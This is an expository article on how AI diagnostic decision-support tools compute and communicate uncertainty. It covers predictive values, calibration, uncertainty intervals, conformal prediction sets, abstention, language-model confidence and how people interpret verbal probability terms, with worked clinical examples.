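# Communicating diagnostic uncertainty from AI decision support to clinicians and patients

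## Diagnostic uncertainty and the numbers that describe it

Diagnostic uncertainty means not knowing which condition, if any, a patient has, given the information so far. Clinicians have always worked with it, and many now also use decision-support tools, software that gives a clinician or patient a diagnosis, risk or recommendation about one patient and leaves the decision to a person. For example, one tool marks head scans that may show bleeding, and another estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Any of these outputs can be wrong, so whoever acts on one needs some idea of how likely that is. To convey that likelihood, someone has to calculate it and express it in words or pictures that the reader understands as intended.

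In *Defining and Measuring Diagnostic Uncertainty in Medicine*, Bhise, Rajan and colleagues (2017) reviewed 123 articles on diagnostic uncertainty and found no definition of the term in any of them. They proposed defining it as a clinician's "subjective perception of an inability" to explain the patient's problem accurately. This definition suits a survey of clinicians, but it suits software less well because a program has no perceptions and because a doctor can feel certain and be wrong.

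Researchers have classified medical uncertainty since at least the 1950s, when the sociologist Renée Fox separated gaps in a doctor's learning from gaps in medical knowledge. In 1991, Beresford distinguished a shortage of data from the difficulty of applying general knowledge to one patient, and added the uncertainty that comes from personal relationships. In 2011, Han and colleagues classified uncertainty by probability, ambiguity (missing or conflicting evidence) and complexity.

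### Where it arises

*Coping with uncertainty in clinical practice* (Scott, Doust and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an older, overweight smoker with cardiac risk factors who gets breathless on exertion. Heart failure, chronic lung disease or poor fitness could each explain the breathlessness. Uncertainty begins before any examination, when the patient has to decide whether to see a doctor. The review *Patient and clinician experiences of uncertainty in the diagnostic process* (2021) traces uncertainty from that decision through the gathering and interpretation of information to the working diagnosis and the clinician's explanation of it.

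Patients may leave out a key detail when they give their history. Tests narrow the possibilities but often don't settle the diagnosis. AHRQ, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, describes an 80-year-old man with high blood pressure and swollen legs who asks for a blood test for heart failure. His chance of having heart failure is about 2%. An abnormal result would raise it to about 8%, so he would still very probably not have the condition.

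The working diagnosis may be a single condition or a list. The National Academies' *Improving Diagnosis in Health Care* (2015) advises clinicians to share it with the patient and explain how uncertain it is. In the same conversation, the clinician can set up a safety net by naming the warning signs that should bring the patient back.

Many patients never get more than a working diagnosis. Scott and colleagues cite a US emergency department where almost a third of 592 patients with acute breathlessness remained undiagnosed after a full work-up. *Emergency Medicine Resident Perceptions About the Need for Increased Training* cites an estimate that at least 37% of patients sent home from emergency departments are given a diagnosis that names a symptom, such as chest pain, but not its cause.

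### One tool, 1,000 scans

Suppose a tool analyses 1,000 head scans for bleeding inside the skull, and 50 of the patients have a bleed. Prevalence, the share of the group who have the condition, is 5%. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the tool flags. At 90% sensitivity, the tool flags 45 of the 50 and misses 5. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom the tool leaves unflagged. At 90% specificity, it leaves 855 of the other 950 unflagged and wrongly flags 95.

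A clinician looking at a flag needs the positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who have the condition. Here 45 of the 140 flags are right, so it is 32%. The false discovery rate, the share of flags that are wrong, is therefore 68%, even though the tool gives the correct answer on 90% of all scans. Of the 860 negative results, 5 are wrong, so the false omission rate is 0.6%.

The same tool behaves differently in a group with more bleeds:

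| Per 1,000 scans, 90% sensitivity and specificity | 5% prevalence | 20% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Bleeds flagged | 45 | 180 |
| Bleeds missed | 5 | 20 |
| False flags | 95 | 80 |
| Correct negatives | 855 | 720 |
| Positive predictive value | 45 of 140 (32%) | 180 of 260 (69%) |
| False discovery rate | 95 of 140 (68%) | 80 of 260 (31%) |
| False omission rate | 5 of 860 (0.6%) | 20 of 740 (2.7%) |

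The general formula, which clinicians often get wrong when they have to work it out themselves, is:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

The example slightly understates the performance of current products. *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection* (Alhasan, Azzam and colleagues, 2025) pooled studies of commercial tools and found 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity. At 5% prevalence, there would be roughly half as many false positives as in the example, but the positive predictive value would still be just under 50%.

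A tool can perform much worse at an individual hospital. Antulov, Kusk and colleagues (2026), in *Real-World Integration of an Automated Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection*, checked the output of a commercial product, RAPID ICH, on 844 emergency scans taken at a Danish hospital in 2021. Sixty-three scans (7.5%) showed a bleed. The tool flagged 55 of those and missed 8. It also flagged 203 scans without a bleed, so 21% of its flags were right (its positive predictive value). Low prevalence explains only part of this. Specificity at the hospital was 74%, compared with 94.3% in the US regulator's clearance for that version. At the cleared specificity and sensitivity (89.9%), the tool would have raised about 45 false flags in such a group, and its positive predictive value would have been about 56%.

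Introductory accounts such as *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* treat sensitivity and specificity as generally stable for a given test, with only the predictive values changing with prevalence. The Danish data give reason for caution about that assumption. The patients' median age was 67, and calcium deposits, which become more common with age, accounted for 58 of the false flags. The version studied is old, and its successor has better published figures. Rare conditions are also difficult for human readers. A first-year radiology resident read the same scans with 95% sensitivity and 91% specificity, much like the tool in the worked example, and fewer than half of the resident's positive calls were correct.

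Many tools also attach a confidence score to each output, estimating how likely it is to be right. These scores are well calibrated if they match outcomes, so that about 70% of the cases scored 70% have the condition. If the tool in the example printed "90%" beside every flag, it would be poorly calibrated, because only 32% of the flagged patients are bleeding. If it printed "69%", it would be well calibrated at the hospital with 20% prevalence but would overstate the risk about twofold at the hospital with 5%. A well-calibrated score can still be useless. A program that printed "5%" on all 1,000 scans would be perfectly calibrated but would not help anyone find the 50 bleeds.

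### What "90%" could mean

A radiologist who sees "90%" next to a scan might take it as the tool's average accuracy, as the probability that this patient has a bleed, or as a sign that the probability itself is firmly established. Any of these can be true without the others.

Average accuracy describes past performance over a group. *The Clinician's Veto* (LaRocco, Tan and colleagues, 2026) contrasts it with information about each prediction at the moment of decision, and notes that current regulation deals almost exclusively with aggregate figures. A treatment decision depends on the probability for the individual patient. In the example, that probability is 32% if the radiologist knows only that the tool flagged the scan, even if the tool's average accuracy is high.

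A model's estimate of that probability is itself uncertain. Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, give the example of CRASH, a calculator for patients with traumatic brain injury. For a hypothetical 54-year-old, it estimates a 59% risk of death or severe disability within six months, with a 95% uncertainty interval from 47.7% to 69.3%. The interval reflects how much the 59% might have changed if the developers had built the model on a different sample of patients. Small samples make the interval very wide. When the same researchers built a model of death after heart attack from only 500 patients, one person's estimated risk was 24%, with an interval from about 8% to 58%.

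Riley and colleagues argue for computing the uncertainty interval around a patient's estimated risk. People can use the best guess to choose what to do now, and the interval to judge whether to get more information first. Accounting for uncertainty occasionally shifts the best guess too. They describe a man who would want a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were 5% or more. The standard equation puts his risk at 5.1%, but averaging over the model's uncertainty puts it at 4.7%, below his threshold. Riley and colleagues accept that clinicians should not present the interval to every patient by default. There is a reasonable case that nobody at the bedside needs it, because a 30% risk already leaves the patient's outcome uncertain and a second layer of doubt may only confuse.

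Even a wide confidence interval can understate the uncertainty in one patient's risk estimate. Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025), in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, trained 59,400 models to estimate the risk that an ovarian tumour was malignant and applied them all to the same 100 patients. The models differed in their random training sample, their statistical method, how they defined the measurements and which of three hospitals supplied the data. As a group they ranked malignant above benign tumours very well. With 10,000 training patients, changing only the random sample produced estimates for the same patient that spanned 4 percentage points on average. Varying everything widened the average range to 39 points, and for one patient it reached 99. On average, 11% of the models placed a patient on the opposite side of the treatment threshold from the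 majority. The large training sets were synthetic, and malignancy was common (37%), which produces wider ranges than a rare disease would. Still, an ordinary confidence interval covers only the variation from random sampling, and a calibration check does not measure how uncertain one patient's estimate is.

### Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty

Statisticians classify uncertainty by its source. Aleatory uncertainty comes from variation between similar patients. Two people with identical measurements can have different outcomes, and even the best possible model could not tell them apart from those measurements. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limitations in the model or its training data, and improving either can reduce it.

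The allergy model in *Bayesian network-based risk stratification of allergic sensitization using NHANES population data*, built on US survey data, illustrates both kinds of uncertainty. For people with middling levels of the antibody IgE and a normal count of eosinophils (a white blood cell), the model estimates a 44% probability of allergic sensitisation. Data from more such people would make the estimate more precise but leave it close to 44%, because the group includes both sensitised and unsensitised people. The estimate for people with low IgE and a very high eosinophil count is itself unreliable, because it is based on only 36 participants.

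If a faint speck on a head scan could be either blood or calcium, the uncertainty is aleatory. Uncertainty about a child's scan is epistemic if the developers trained the model only on adults. The boundary between the two types depends on what information the model receives, since a sharper scan might show what the speck is. Doctors also use the terms somewhat differently. Scott and colleagues use "epistemic uncertainty" to mean missing or conflicting scientific evidence on a clinical question.

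Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty call for different responses. *Before the Clinic* (2025), a set of design principles for healthcare AI, treats aleatory uncertainty as a prompt for further evaluation of the patient and epistemic uncertainty as a reason for the tool to abstain, giving no answer and leaving the case to a person. Clinicians seem to agree. When LaRocco and colleagues surveyed 136 US prescribers about a hypothetical prescribing system, respondents preferred a summary of the competing options when the case was truly ambiguous, and leaned towards seeing no recommendation when the system lacked relevant experience. These were stated preferences about imagined cases, and the prescribers might act differently with a patient waiting.

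### From the model to the patient

Information about uncertainty can be lost each time it is passed on, and the first loss often happens in the software. Most clinical prediction models output a single risk without an interval around it. The CRASH calculator for brain injury shows an interval, but the IMPACT calculator does not. If developers leave the interval out, users cannot recover it without the original data or extra details of the model.

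The software may use a threshold to convert the number into a label before displaying it. In the allergy model, probabilities of 45% and 65% both become "intermediate". RAPID ICH marks images "suspected hemorrhage" without indicating how likely a hemorrhage is. It leaves scans it treats as negative unmarked, and at the Danish hospital 8 of 586 such scans contained a hemorrhage.

The clinician then has to turn the label into a judgement about one person, allowing for prevalence and for information the tool did not have. In conversation, clinicians often express this judgement in words, and AHRQ warns that "likely", "probably" and "maybe" mean different things to different people. Patients may also hear a number without its context. A contributor from a patient group for Ewing sarcoma, a bone cancer, told Riley and colleagues about a consultant who had given a "70% chance of survival". Looking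 back, the contributor wondered how reliable that figure was, and thought an uncertainty interval might have changed the treatment.

Less detailed uncertainty information is sometimes more useful. *Bayesian uncertainty estimation improves clinical decision making in medical AI agents* (2026) reports an experiment in which uncertainty estimates were given to another AI system, which gave diagnostic advice using findings from chest X-rays. Raw uncertainty scores did not help that system, but a yes-or-no warning of likely error cut its confident misdiagnoses on unreliable findings from 8.5% to 2.7%. People may or may not respond the same way.

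### Relying on the tool

How the clinician uses the output matters most in the end. Overreliance is following the tool when it is wrong, as when a radiologist correctly reads a white spot as calcium, then sees a flag and reports a bleed that isn't there. One cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. Underreliance is rejecting the tool when it is right, as when a radiologist dismisses a correct flag on a small bleed after dozens of false alarms. Appropriate reliance is following the tool when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. For example, a radiologist looks again at a flagged area, finds a bleed that the first reading missed, and changes the report.

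Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, counted such decisions among 223 dermatologists. Each judged 24 images of skin lesions as benign or malignant, first alone and then with AI advice that the researchers had made wrong in 5 cases. In 569 decisions the dermatologist started out right and the advice was wrong; 82 times the dermatologist switched to the wrong answer, and 487 times held firm. In 1,384 decisions the dermatologist started out wrong and the advice was right. Only 139 of those ended in a correction, and 1,245 did not. Underreliance was by far the bigger problem, and overall accuracy rose by about one percentage point. (The scoring counted an undecided answer as wrong, so some of the 1,245 were hesitations and not firm errors.)

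Other groups tend to accept AI advice too readily. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* found that a small sample of participants, mostly nurses, accepted half of the incorrect recommendations in short primary care cases.

All of these labels depend on the true diagnosis, which the clinician does not know at the time. They also give every error the same weight. In the group with 5% prevalence, a radiologist who dismissed all 140 flags unread would correctly override the tool 95 times but would send 45 people home with a bleed.

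## How AI tools compute and express uncertainty

A diagnostic tool usually produces a number for each condition it can recognise. Its developers can show those numbers as probabilities, put intervals around them, reduce them to a short list of diagnoses, or have the tool withhold an answer. A language model can also describe its confidence in a sentence. Researchers can work out mathematically what each output guarantees and what a perfectly rational user could do with it, but not what clinicians will do with it.

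### Probabilities and the treatment threshold

Take the breathless smoker whose symptoms could come from heart failure, chronic lung disease or poor fitness. Suppose the last layer of a neural network gives the three conditions raw scores of 2.0, 1.4 and 0.7. A formula known as softmax turns these into positive numbers that add up to 1:

probability of a condition = e^(its score) ÷ (sum of e^(score) over all the conditions)

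The results are 55%, 30% and 15%. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* that the formula doesn't ensure that these percentages match how often such patients have each condition. Developers can correct them using cases with known diagnoses that they kept out of training. In temperature scaling, they divide every raw score by the same number before applying softmax, choosing the number that best fits the known diagnoses. Dividing by 2 would change the example to 44%, 33% and 23%, which lowers the confidence but keeps the order the same. A single number can't correct every kind of error, and the amount of data needed for full calibration grows exponentially with the number of conditions.

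Calibration is worth this effort because it makes a probability easy to use. In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025) restate the standard result that someone who has only a calibrated forecast and wants the best average outcome can't do better than to act as if the forecast were true.

Acting on a probability also requires a view of what is at stake. In 1975 Pauker and Kassirer described the therapeutic threshold, the probability of disease at which treating and not treating are equally good. *The threshold model revisited* sets out the calculation. Benefit is how much better off treatment leaves a patient who has the disease, and harm is how much worse off it leaves a patient who doesn't. Treatment is worthwhile if

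probability × benefit > (1 − probability) × harm

and so the threshold is

harm ÷ (harm + benefit)

With a harm of 1 and a benefit of 4, the threshold is 1 ÷ 5, or 20%. Treating 100 patients who each have a 20% probability would help 20 by 4 units each and harm 80 by 1 unit each, so the total benefit and total harm would both be 80 units.

Treatment thresholds vary widely between diseases. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* contrasts malaria, which doctors may treat even when it isn't very probable, with lung cancer, where they want near-certainty before starting chemotherapy. *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* also includes money, subtracting the cost of treatment from the benefit and adding it to the harm, so an expensive drug needs a more probable diagnosis. But there is no agreed method for choosing the numbers. *Decision-making in the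 diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* notes that the threshold depends on how ill the patient is and on the weight each clinician and patient gives to each risk. Software that flags every case above 50% has a built-in threshold that gives equal weight to a missed case and an unnecessary treatment.

Often the clinician can also order a test. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two thresholds for the probability of disease. The clinician should withhold treatment without testing if the probability is below the lower threshold, and treat without testing if it is above the upper one. Suppose a test would settle the diagnosis but impose a burden on the patient of 0.3, on the same scale as the harm of 1. Testing is then the best choice when the probability is between 7.5% and 70%. Outside that range, the result would change the decision too rarely to justify the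 burden.

A calibrated probability is right on average across the patients who receive it, but a clinician may be able to tell those patients apart. Suppose a tool gives 100 patients a probability of 15%, and 15 of them have the disease. A clinician who treats only at 20% or above, with no further test, would treat none of them. But suppose 20 of the 100 mention a symptom that is missing from the tool's data, and 9 of those 20 have the disease. Their probability is 45%, so the clinician should override the tool and treat them, even though the tool is perfectly calibrated. Hullman and colleagues argue that calibration is enough to determine how to use a probability only when the user has no extra information, in which case they would expect full automation to produce the best decisions.

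### Intervals and the value of another test

Developers often use the bootstrap to put an interval around a patient's probability. They draw patients at random from the training data, allowing repeats, until they have a new dataset of the original size, and then rebuild the model on it. They repeat this several hundred times, each time getting a new estimate for the same patient, and the middle 95% of the estimates form the interval. Bayesian methods start from a range of plausible model settings, narrow that range using the data, and calculate the patient's risk across the settings that remain. Bayesian methods have seen limited use with large image models because of the computation they require.

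Neither method offers much of a guarantee for one patient. If the training data contain no children, resampling the data can't reveal how children differ. According to *Effective sample size quantifies uncertainty in individual risk*, the bootstrap also lacks formal guarantees for many machine-learning methods. Follow-up can't check the interval as it can check a probability, because it shows only whether the patient has heart failure, not whether the risk was really 31%. Hullman and colleagues cite proofs that no scoring rule based on such outcomes can ensure that a model faithfully reports its uncertainty about the risk.

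For an immediate decision the interval doesn't matter. With a harm of 1 and a benefit of 4, treating a patient with risk *p* gains 4*p* − (1 − *p*), or 5*p* − 1, on average. This is a straight line, so averaging the gain over a range of possible risks gives the same answer as calculating it once at the average risk. At 31% the gain is 0.55. Someone who has to decide now should treat, whether the tool reports 29 to 33% or 10 to 60%. (The central estimate has to be the average over the model's uncertainty. That average can differ slightly from the standard estimate, as it did in the biopsy example that Riley and colleagues give.)

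If treatment can wait, the wide interval can justify another test first. Suppose a blood result is missing, and the tool has calculated the patient's risk under each plausible value of it. For simplicity, assume the result would put the risk at either 10% or 52%, with equal probability, so the average is still 31%. Treating at once gains 0.55. With the test, the clinician would treat only at 52%, where the gain is 1.6, and withhold treatment at 10%, where it would do more harm than good. The average gain is then 0.80, which is 0.25 more than treating at once, so the test is worthwhile if its burden is less than 0.25. If the two possible risks were 29% and 33%, the clinician would treat either way, so the test would have no value.

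This argument depends on why the interval is wide. If 10 to 60% reflects a small training sample, a blood test on this patient won't show which risk estimate was right, though a model built from more patients might. The definitive test in the earlier example would be equally useful with either interval, because its value depends on how many such patients have the disease, which is best estimated at 31% in both cases. A displayed range is therefore little help in deciding whether to test unless the user knows which sources of uncertainty it includes.

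Where an uncertainty interval lies can matter more than its width. *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size* gives the example of statins, which doctors typically consider when a patient's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease reaches 10%. An interval from 30 to 95% is very wide, but every value in it supports considering a statin. An interval from 5 to 30% is less than half as wide but includes the threshold, so it leaves the decision unclear. A developer deciding how much data to collect could reasonably aim for narrower intervals near the threshold than far above it.

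Thomassen, Hackmann and colleagues (2025) propose expressing the same uncertainty as an effective number of similar patients. By a rough calculation, an estimate of 31% with an interval of 29 to 33% is about as precise as a rate observed in 2,000 similar patients, while the same estimate with an interval of 10 to 60% is about as precise as a rate observed in 13.

### Prediction sets

A prediction set is a list of possible diagnoses built to contain the true one in a chosen share of cases. The usual way to build one is conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and their colleagues developed in the 1990s. It works with any model that scores the possible diagnoses, even if the scores aren't calibrated.

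Suppose developers want sets that contain the true diagnosis 90% of the time, and have 19 cases with known diagnoses that they didn't use in training.

1. For each case, they look up the probability that the model gave to the true diagnosis and subtract it from 1. This is the error score. A model that gave the true diagnosis 70% gets an error score of 0.30.
2. They sort the 19 scores from smallest to largest.
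3. They add 1 to the number of cases and multiply by the target: 20 × 0.9 = 18. (If the answer isn't a whole number, they round it up.) The 18th smallest score is the cut-off. Say it is 0.80.
4. For a new patient, they include every diagnosis whose error score would be 0.80 or less, which means every diagnosis that the model gives at least 20%.

The smoker with 55%, 30% and 15% gets a set of two. Other patients get shorter or longer lists:

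| Heart failure | Lung disease | Poor fitness | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 30% | 15% | Heart failure, lung disease |
| 85% | 10% | 5% | Heart failure |
| 40% | 35% | 25% | All three |

This 20% cutoff comes from the model's past errors and is unrelated to the 20% treatment threshold, which came from weighing harm against benefit. With more possible conditions, every diagnosis for a patient might fall below 20%, leaving the set empty.

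The 90% depends on where the new patient's error score, which nobody can calculate yet, would rank among the 19 known ones. If the new patient comes from the same population as the others, that score is equally likely to fall in any of the 20 positions. It therefore has an 18 in 20, or 90%, chance of being among the 18 smallest, in which case the set contains the true diagnosis. The technical condition is exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the order of the cases wouldn't change their joint probability. A move to a hospital with older patients could violate this condition, and the 90% would then no longer hold.

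Asking for more certainty makes the lists longer. A 95% target would use the largest of the 19 scores. A 99% target would need a 20th score, which doesn't exist, so the list would have to include every diagnosis to guarantee 99%.

The 90% guarantee is an average over the long run of patients, and some patients' sets are more likely than others to contain the true diagnosis. If the model's probabilities in the table are correct, the smoker's set has an 85% chance of containing it, and the set of all three diagnoses has a 100% chance. Without further assumptions about the data, no method can usefully guarantee 90% for each individual. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (Bellotti and Zhao, 2025) describes a patient whose 95% set contains diseases B and D, and explains this as a 95% probability that the patient has one or the other. Hullman and colleagues warn against that reading.

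The coverage guarantee doesn't hold for each disease either. Suppose 900 of 1,000 patients have a common condition and 100 have a rare one. If the sets contain the true diagnosis for 855 of the first group and 45 of the second, they meet a 90% target overall but miss more than half of the rare cases. Developers can calibrate separately for each disease or patient group, but each then needs its own calibration cases. At a 90% target, the method needs at least nine cases per group to exclude any diagnosis.

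The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration samples, so coverage from any one sample may be higher or lower. With only 19 cases, there is about a 1 in 12 chance that the resulting cut-off will cover fewer than 80% of future patients. With 1,000 cases, coverage would usually be between 88% and 92%.

### Acting on a prediction set

The smoker's doctor now has a list of two diagnoses and no indication of which is more likely. Hullman and colleagues argue that the best use of such a list, called a prediction set, is "underdefined". Given a statement of harms and benefits, a calibrated probability determines what a rational person should do, but a prediction set doesn't, because different assumptions about what lies behind the set lead to different decisions.

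Suppose that 45% of breathless patients at this clinic have lung disease, 15% have heart failure and 40% are unfit. One doctor might assign 90% to lung disease and heart failure together and keep their usual three-to-one ratio, which gives 67.5% for lung disease and 22.5% for heart failure. Another might ignore the remaining 10% and give each disease 50%. If heart failure treatment were worthwhile above a 40% probability, the first doctor would withhold it and the second would give it. The model had put heart failure at 55%, well ahead of lung disease, but the set doesn't show that. A doctor could calculate the correct probabilities from past records of how often each possible set occurred with each diagnosis, but few would have those records.

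Hullman and colleagues don't conclude that tools should avoid prediction sets. People may not use probabilities ideally either, and a short list can save effort when there are hundreds of conditions to consider. It can also remind a doctor of a possibility that recent cases have led them to overlook.

Kiyani and colleagues had offered a partial answer a month earlier. Their decision maker is risk-averse and wants the highest benefit that can be guaranteed in, say, 90% of cases. They prove that the best rule for this person, given only the set, is to choose the action whose worst result across the diagnoses in the set is least bad. They also prove that a set designed around the person's own harms and benefits keeps all the information this decision maker needs. They agree that calibrated probabilities are the right output for someone who wants the best average result.

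Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, object that this rule takes no account of diagnoses outside the set. They illustrate the problem with chest X-rays and a table of losses, in which higher numbers are worse:

| True condition | No action | Antibiotics | Quarantine | More tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0 | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| Pneumonia | 100 | 0 | 70 | 3 |
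| COVID-19 | 100 | 70 | 0 | 2 |
| Lung opacity | 90 | 60 | 60 | 0 |

If the set contains pneumonia and COVID-19, the worst losses for the four actions are 100, 70, 70 and 3, and the worst-case rule sensibly picks more tests. If the set contains only "normal", the same rule picks no action, with a loss of 0. But a 90% set may be wrong 10% of the time, and doing nothing for a patient with pneumonia costs 100. Wang and Dobriban therefore add a penalty:

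worst loss inside the set + miss rate × (worst loss outside the set − worst loss inside it)

They apply the penalty only when the worst loss outside is larger. Taking no action now scores 0 + 0.1 × 100 = 10, and ordering more tests scores 6, so testing has the better score. They made this table by taking one that Kiyani and colleagues had used and multiplying the losses for the most serious mismatches by ten. With the original losses, taking no action would score 0 + 0.1 × 10 = 1 and would have the better score.

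On a public collection of chest X-rays, the worst-case rule and the new method performed similarly with the milder losses. With the harsher losses, the worst-case rule did much worse as the permitted miss rate rose, while the new method almost eliminated the most serious mistakes. Acting directly on calibrated probabilities produced the lowest average loss with the milder losses, but it made serious mistakes much more often. These results come from computer policies scored against invented losses, and no patient's treatment depended on them.

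A guarantee can also hold on average while one action has a much higher failure rate. *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee* (Zhu, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of surgery. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have an operation, and 40 of them do worse than the promised minimum, as do 60 of the other 900. The overall failure rate is 10%, as promised, but the rate for surgery is 40%. Zhu and colleagues calibrate a separate cut-off for each action, so that the guarantee holds among the patients who receive that action. This can mean longer lists, or choosing a safe default for borderline patients who would have done well with the specialised treatment.

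Even a set that contains the true diagnosis can lead to a harmful action. Li and Yu (2026), in *Certify, Report, or Refuse*, therefore count severe cases that receive an inappropriate action, such as melanoma sent to routine follow-up, and penalise those errors when they build the sets. On chest X-rays, their method cut such errors from 4.68% of severe cases, under the rule of Wang and Dobriban, to 0.54%. The average loss rose from 0.39 to 1.18, mostly a price in extra caution. (Always taking the safe action would have cost 2.94.)

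All of this assumes that the action doesn't change the outcome the model is predicting. The doctor's choice of drug doesn't affect whether a patient already has pneumonia, but it may affect whether the patient survives. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) extends the theory to outcomes that depend on the action, which need a different guarantee and a different way of building the sets.

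These methods answer the objection that nobody can say how to use a prediction set, but only for someone who has first specified the losses and an attitude to risk. They also don't account for what the doctor learned by examining the patient. A hospital could reasonably use them to design an automatic referral rule. But a doctor deciding about one patient could also use the probabilities behind the set, so there is a good case for showing both.

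### Abstention

Developers can have a tool abstain and pass the case to a person when the highest probability falls below a cut-off, the interval includes the treatment threshold, or the prediction set contains more than one diagnosis. In decision theory, abstaining is an action with its own loss, such as a specialist's time or a delay in treatment. It is worthwhile when the expected loss from the best immediate answer is greater than that loss plus the loss that would remain after the case is passed on.

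Passing a case from the tool to a person helps only if that person can do better than the tool. If a scan is ambiguous and the radiologist has only the same scan, passing the case on may just add a delay. Handing over the case helps when the radiologist can ask about symptoms, order another image, or draw on experience with a type of patient that was missing from the training data.

The way developers calibrate a tool's abstention determines what it guarantees. Conformal triage, which Li and Yu describe in their review of earlier work, sorts patients into high-risk, low-risk and uncertain groups. It sends the uncertain group to a person and guarantees the predictive value of the high-risk and low-risk results, which are the answers the tool gives.

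The ordinary 90% guarantee for prediction sets is an average over all patients, so a tool can be wrong more than 10% of the time on the cases it answers. Suppose a tool answers when its set contains exactly one diagnosis and abstains otherwise. Of 1,000 patients, 600 get a set of one, which is correct for 504 of them. The other 400 get longer sets, which contain the true diagnosis for 396. Overall coverage is exactly 90%, but 16% of the tool's answers are wrong. Anyone assessing such a tool needs to know the error rate among the cases it answers. They also need to know what share of cases it answers, because a tool could meet an error target by abstaining on nearly everyone.

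Li and Yu apply abstention to claims about reliability as well as to diagnoses. For one skin image, their system returns two possible cancers, melanoma and squamous-cell carcinoma, and recommends an urgent specialist pathway. It also reports that it has insufficient evidence to certify an error rate of 1% for melanoma. None of the 42 squamous-cell carcinoma cases in the calibration data set aside for safety checks received a harmful action, but Li and Yu decline to certify that the true rate of harmful actions is below 5%. Zero harmful actions in 42 cases is compatible with a true rate of almost 7% at the usual 95% confidence level. When they correct for the many policies and groups they tested, the upper limit is 21.6%.

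### Confidence from a language model

A language model writes its answer one piece of text at a time, calculating a probability for every piece that could come next. If a question lists four diagnoses labelled A to D, developers with access to the model's internal scores can read the probability of each letter. The calculation is again softmax, applied to letters instead of conditions, and the probabilities need the same correction before anyone treats them as calibrated.

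Many commercial models don't expose these scores. Developers can instead ask the same question repeatedly, with some randomness switched on, and count the answers. If 20 attempts at the smoker's case produce heart failure 13 times, lung disease 5 times and poor fitness twice, the estimates are 65%, 25% and 10%. Sampling measures how consistent the model is, so a model that learned something false in training may repeat it 20 times out of 20. If the answers are free text, someone also has to decide that "heart failure" and "cardiac failure" are the same answer before counting them.

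The simplest method is to ask the model how sure it is. The reply, whether "90%" or "very likely", is more generated text, and answers given with "90%" confidence are not guaranteed to be right 90% of the time. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfAgents*, cite evidence that language models often express high confidence in wrong conclusions, and reject self-reported confidence as a basis for deciding which cases need more work. Developers can still use these replies by collecting the answers a model rated "very likely", measuring the percentage that were right, and reporting that percentage instead of the phrase. The percentage applies to future cases only if they resemble the past ones.

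Zhao and colleagues' system gives each option in a multiple-choice medical question a probability, taken from the model's internal scores or from repeated sampling, then uses conformal prediction to build a prediction set. If the set contains one option, the system answers. If it contains more, specialised AI agents search a medical manual for evidence on each option, and the main model reconsiders. With the language model DeepSeek-V3, the system answered 75.7% of one set of exam questions correctly, compared with 65.7% for a single direct answer, but took about ten times as long.

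The statistical guarantee is less secure than the method's name suggests. For each case, Zhao and colleagues calibrate on the questions most similar to it. This may make the cut-off more relevant, but the standard proof requires the new case to be interchangeable with the calibration cases, and it doesn't cover calibration cases chosen for their similarity. The exam format also helps, because the correct answer is always among the options. A patient describing breathlessness to a chatbot supplies no such list, and if the model never suggests the true diagnosis, no cut-off can put it in the set.

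## What people take probability words to mean

Words such as "probable", "likely" and "rare" are called verbal probability expressions. An AI tool that calculates a 70% probability of pneumonia can report it as "probable pneumonia", and a radiologist can use the same phrase without calculating a probability. These expressions work only if readers infer roughly the probability the writer had in mind. Since the 1960s, researchers have tested this by asking people to translate the expressions into numbers.

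### Putting numbers on words

Most of these studies use questionnaires. Participants see a list of phrases, either alone or in a sentence about a disease or side effect, and write a percentage next to each one. The researchers compare the averages of different groups and measure how much individuals differ. Participants don't have to act on their answers, and some may never have attached a number to "likely" before.

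Kong, Barnett and Mosteller (1986), in *How Medical Professionals Evaluate Expressions of Probability*, used a US computer network to survey physicians, medical students and other medical professionals. Participants gave percentages for 12 expressions, each describing the chance that a patient with an unspecified disease would have a certain symptom. The three groups' medians were almost the same. Participants in an earlier study had put seven of the expressions in the same order but given them different values. O'Brien (1989), in *Words or Numbers?*, found that ratings in general practice were also close to those of other medical professionals, and thought it might be possible to codify the phrases for use with patients.

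Andreadis, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, reviewed 33 studies of how lay people interpret probability words, 24 of which asked for numerical estimates, covering 145 terms. The average estimate for "rare" was 7% in one study and 21% in another, and the averages for "common" ranged from 34% to 71%. Individual estimates varied far more than the averages. The reviewers concluded that people interpret the words too variably for clinicians to use them without numbers.

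Hashim (2024), in *Verbal Probability Terms for Communicating Clinical Risk*, argues instead for a standard vocabulary of five terms: "very likely", "likely" (or "probable"), "possible", "unlikely" and "very unlikely". The table shows Hashim's proposed values next to the figures from the earlier review.

| Term | Pooled average (Andreadis) | Averages of separate studies | Individual answers | Proposed value (Hashim) |
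|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 84% | 75–93% | 20–100% | 90% |
| Likely | 72% | 66–94% | Not reported | 70% |
| Probable | 70% | 66–74% | 20–100% | 70% |
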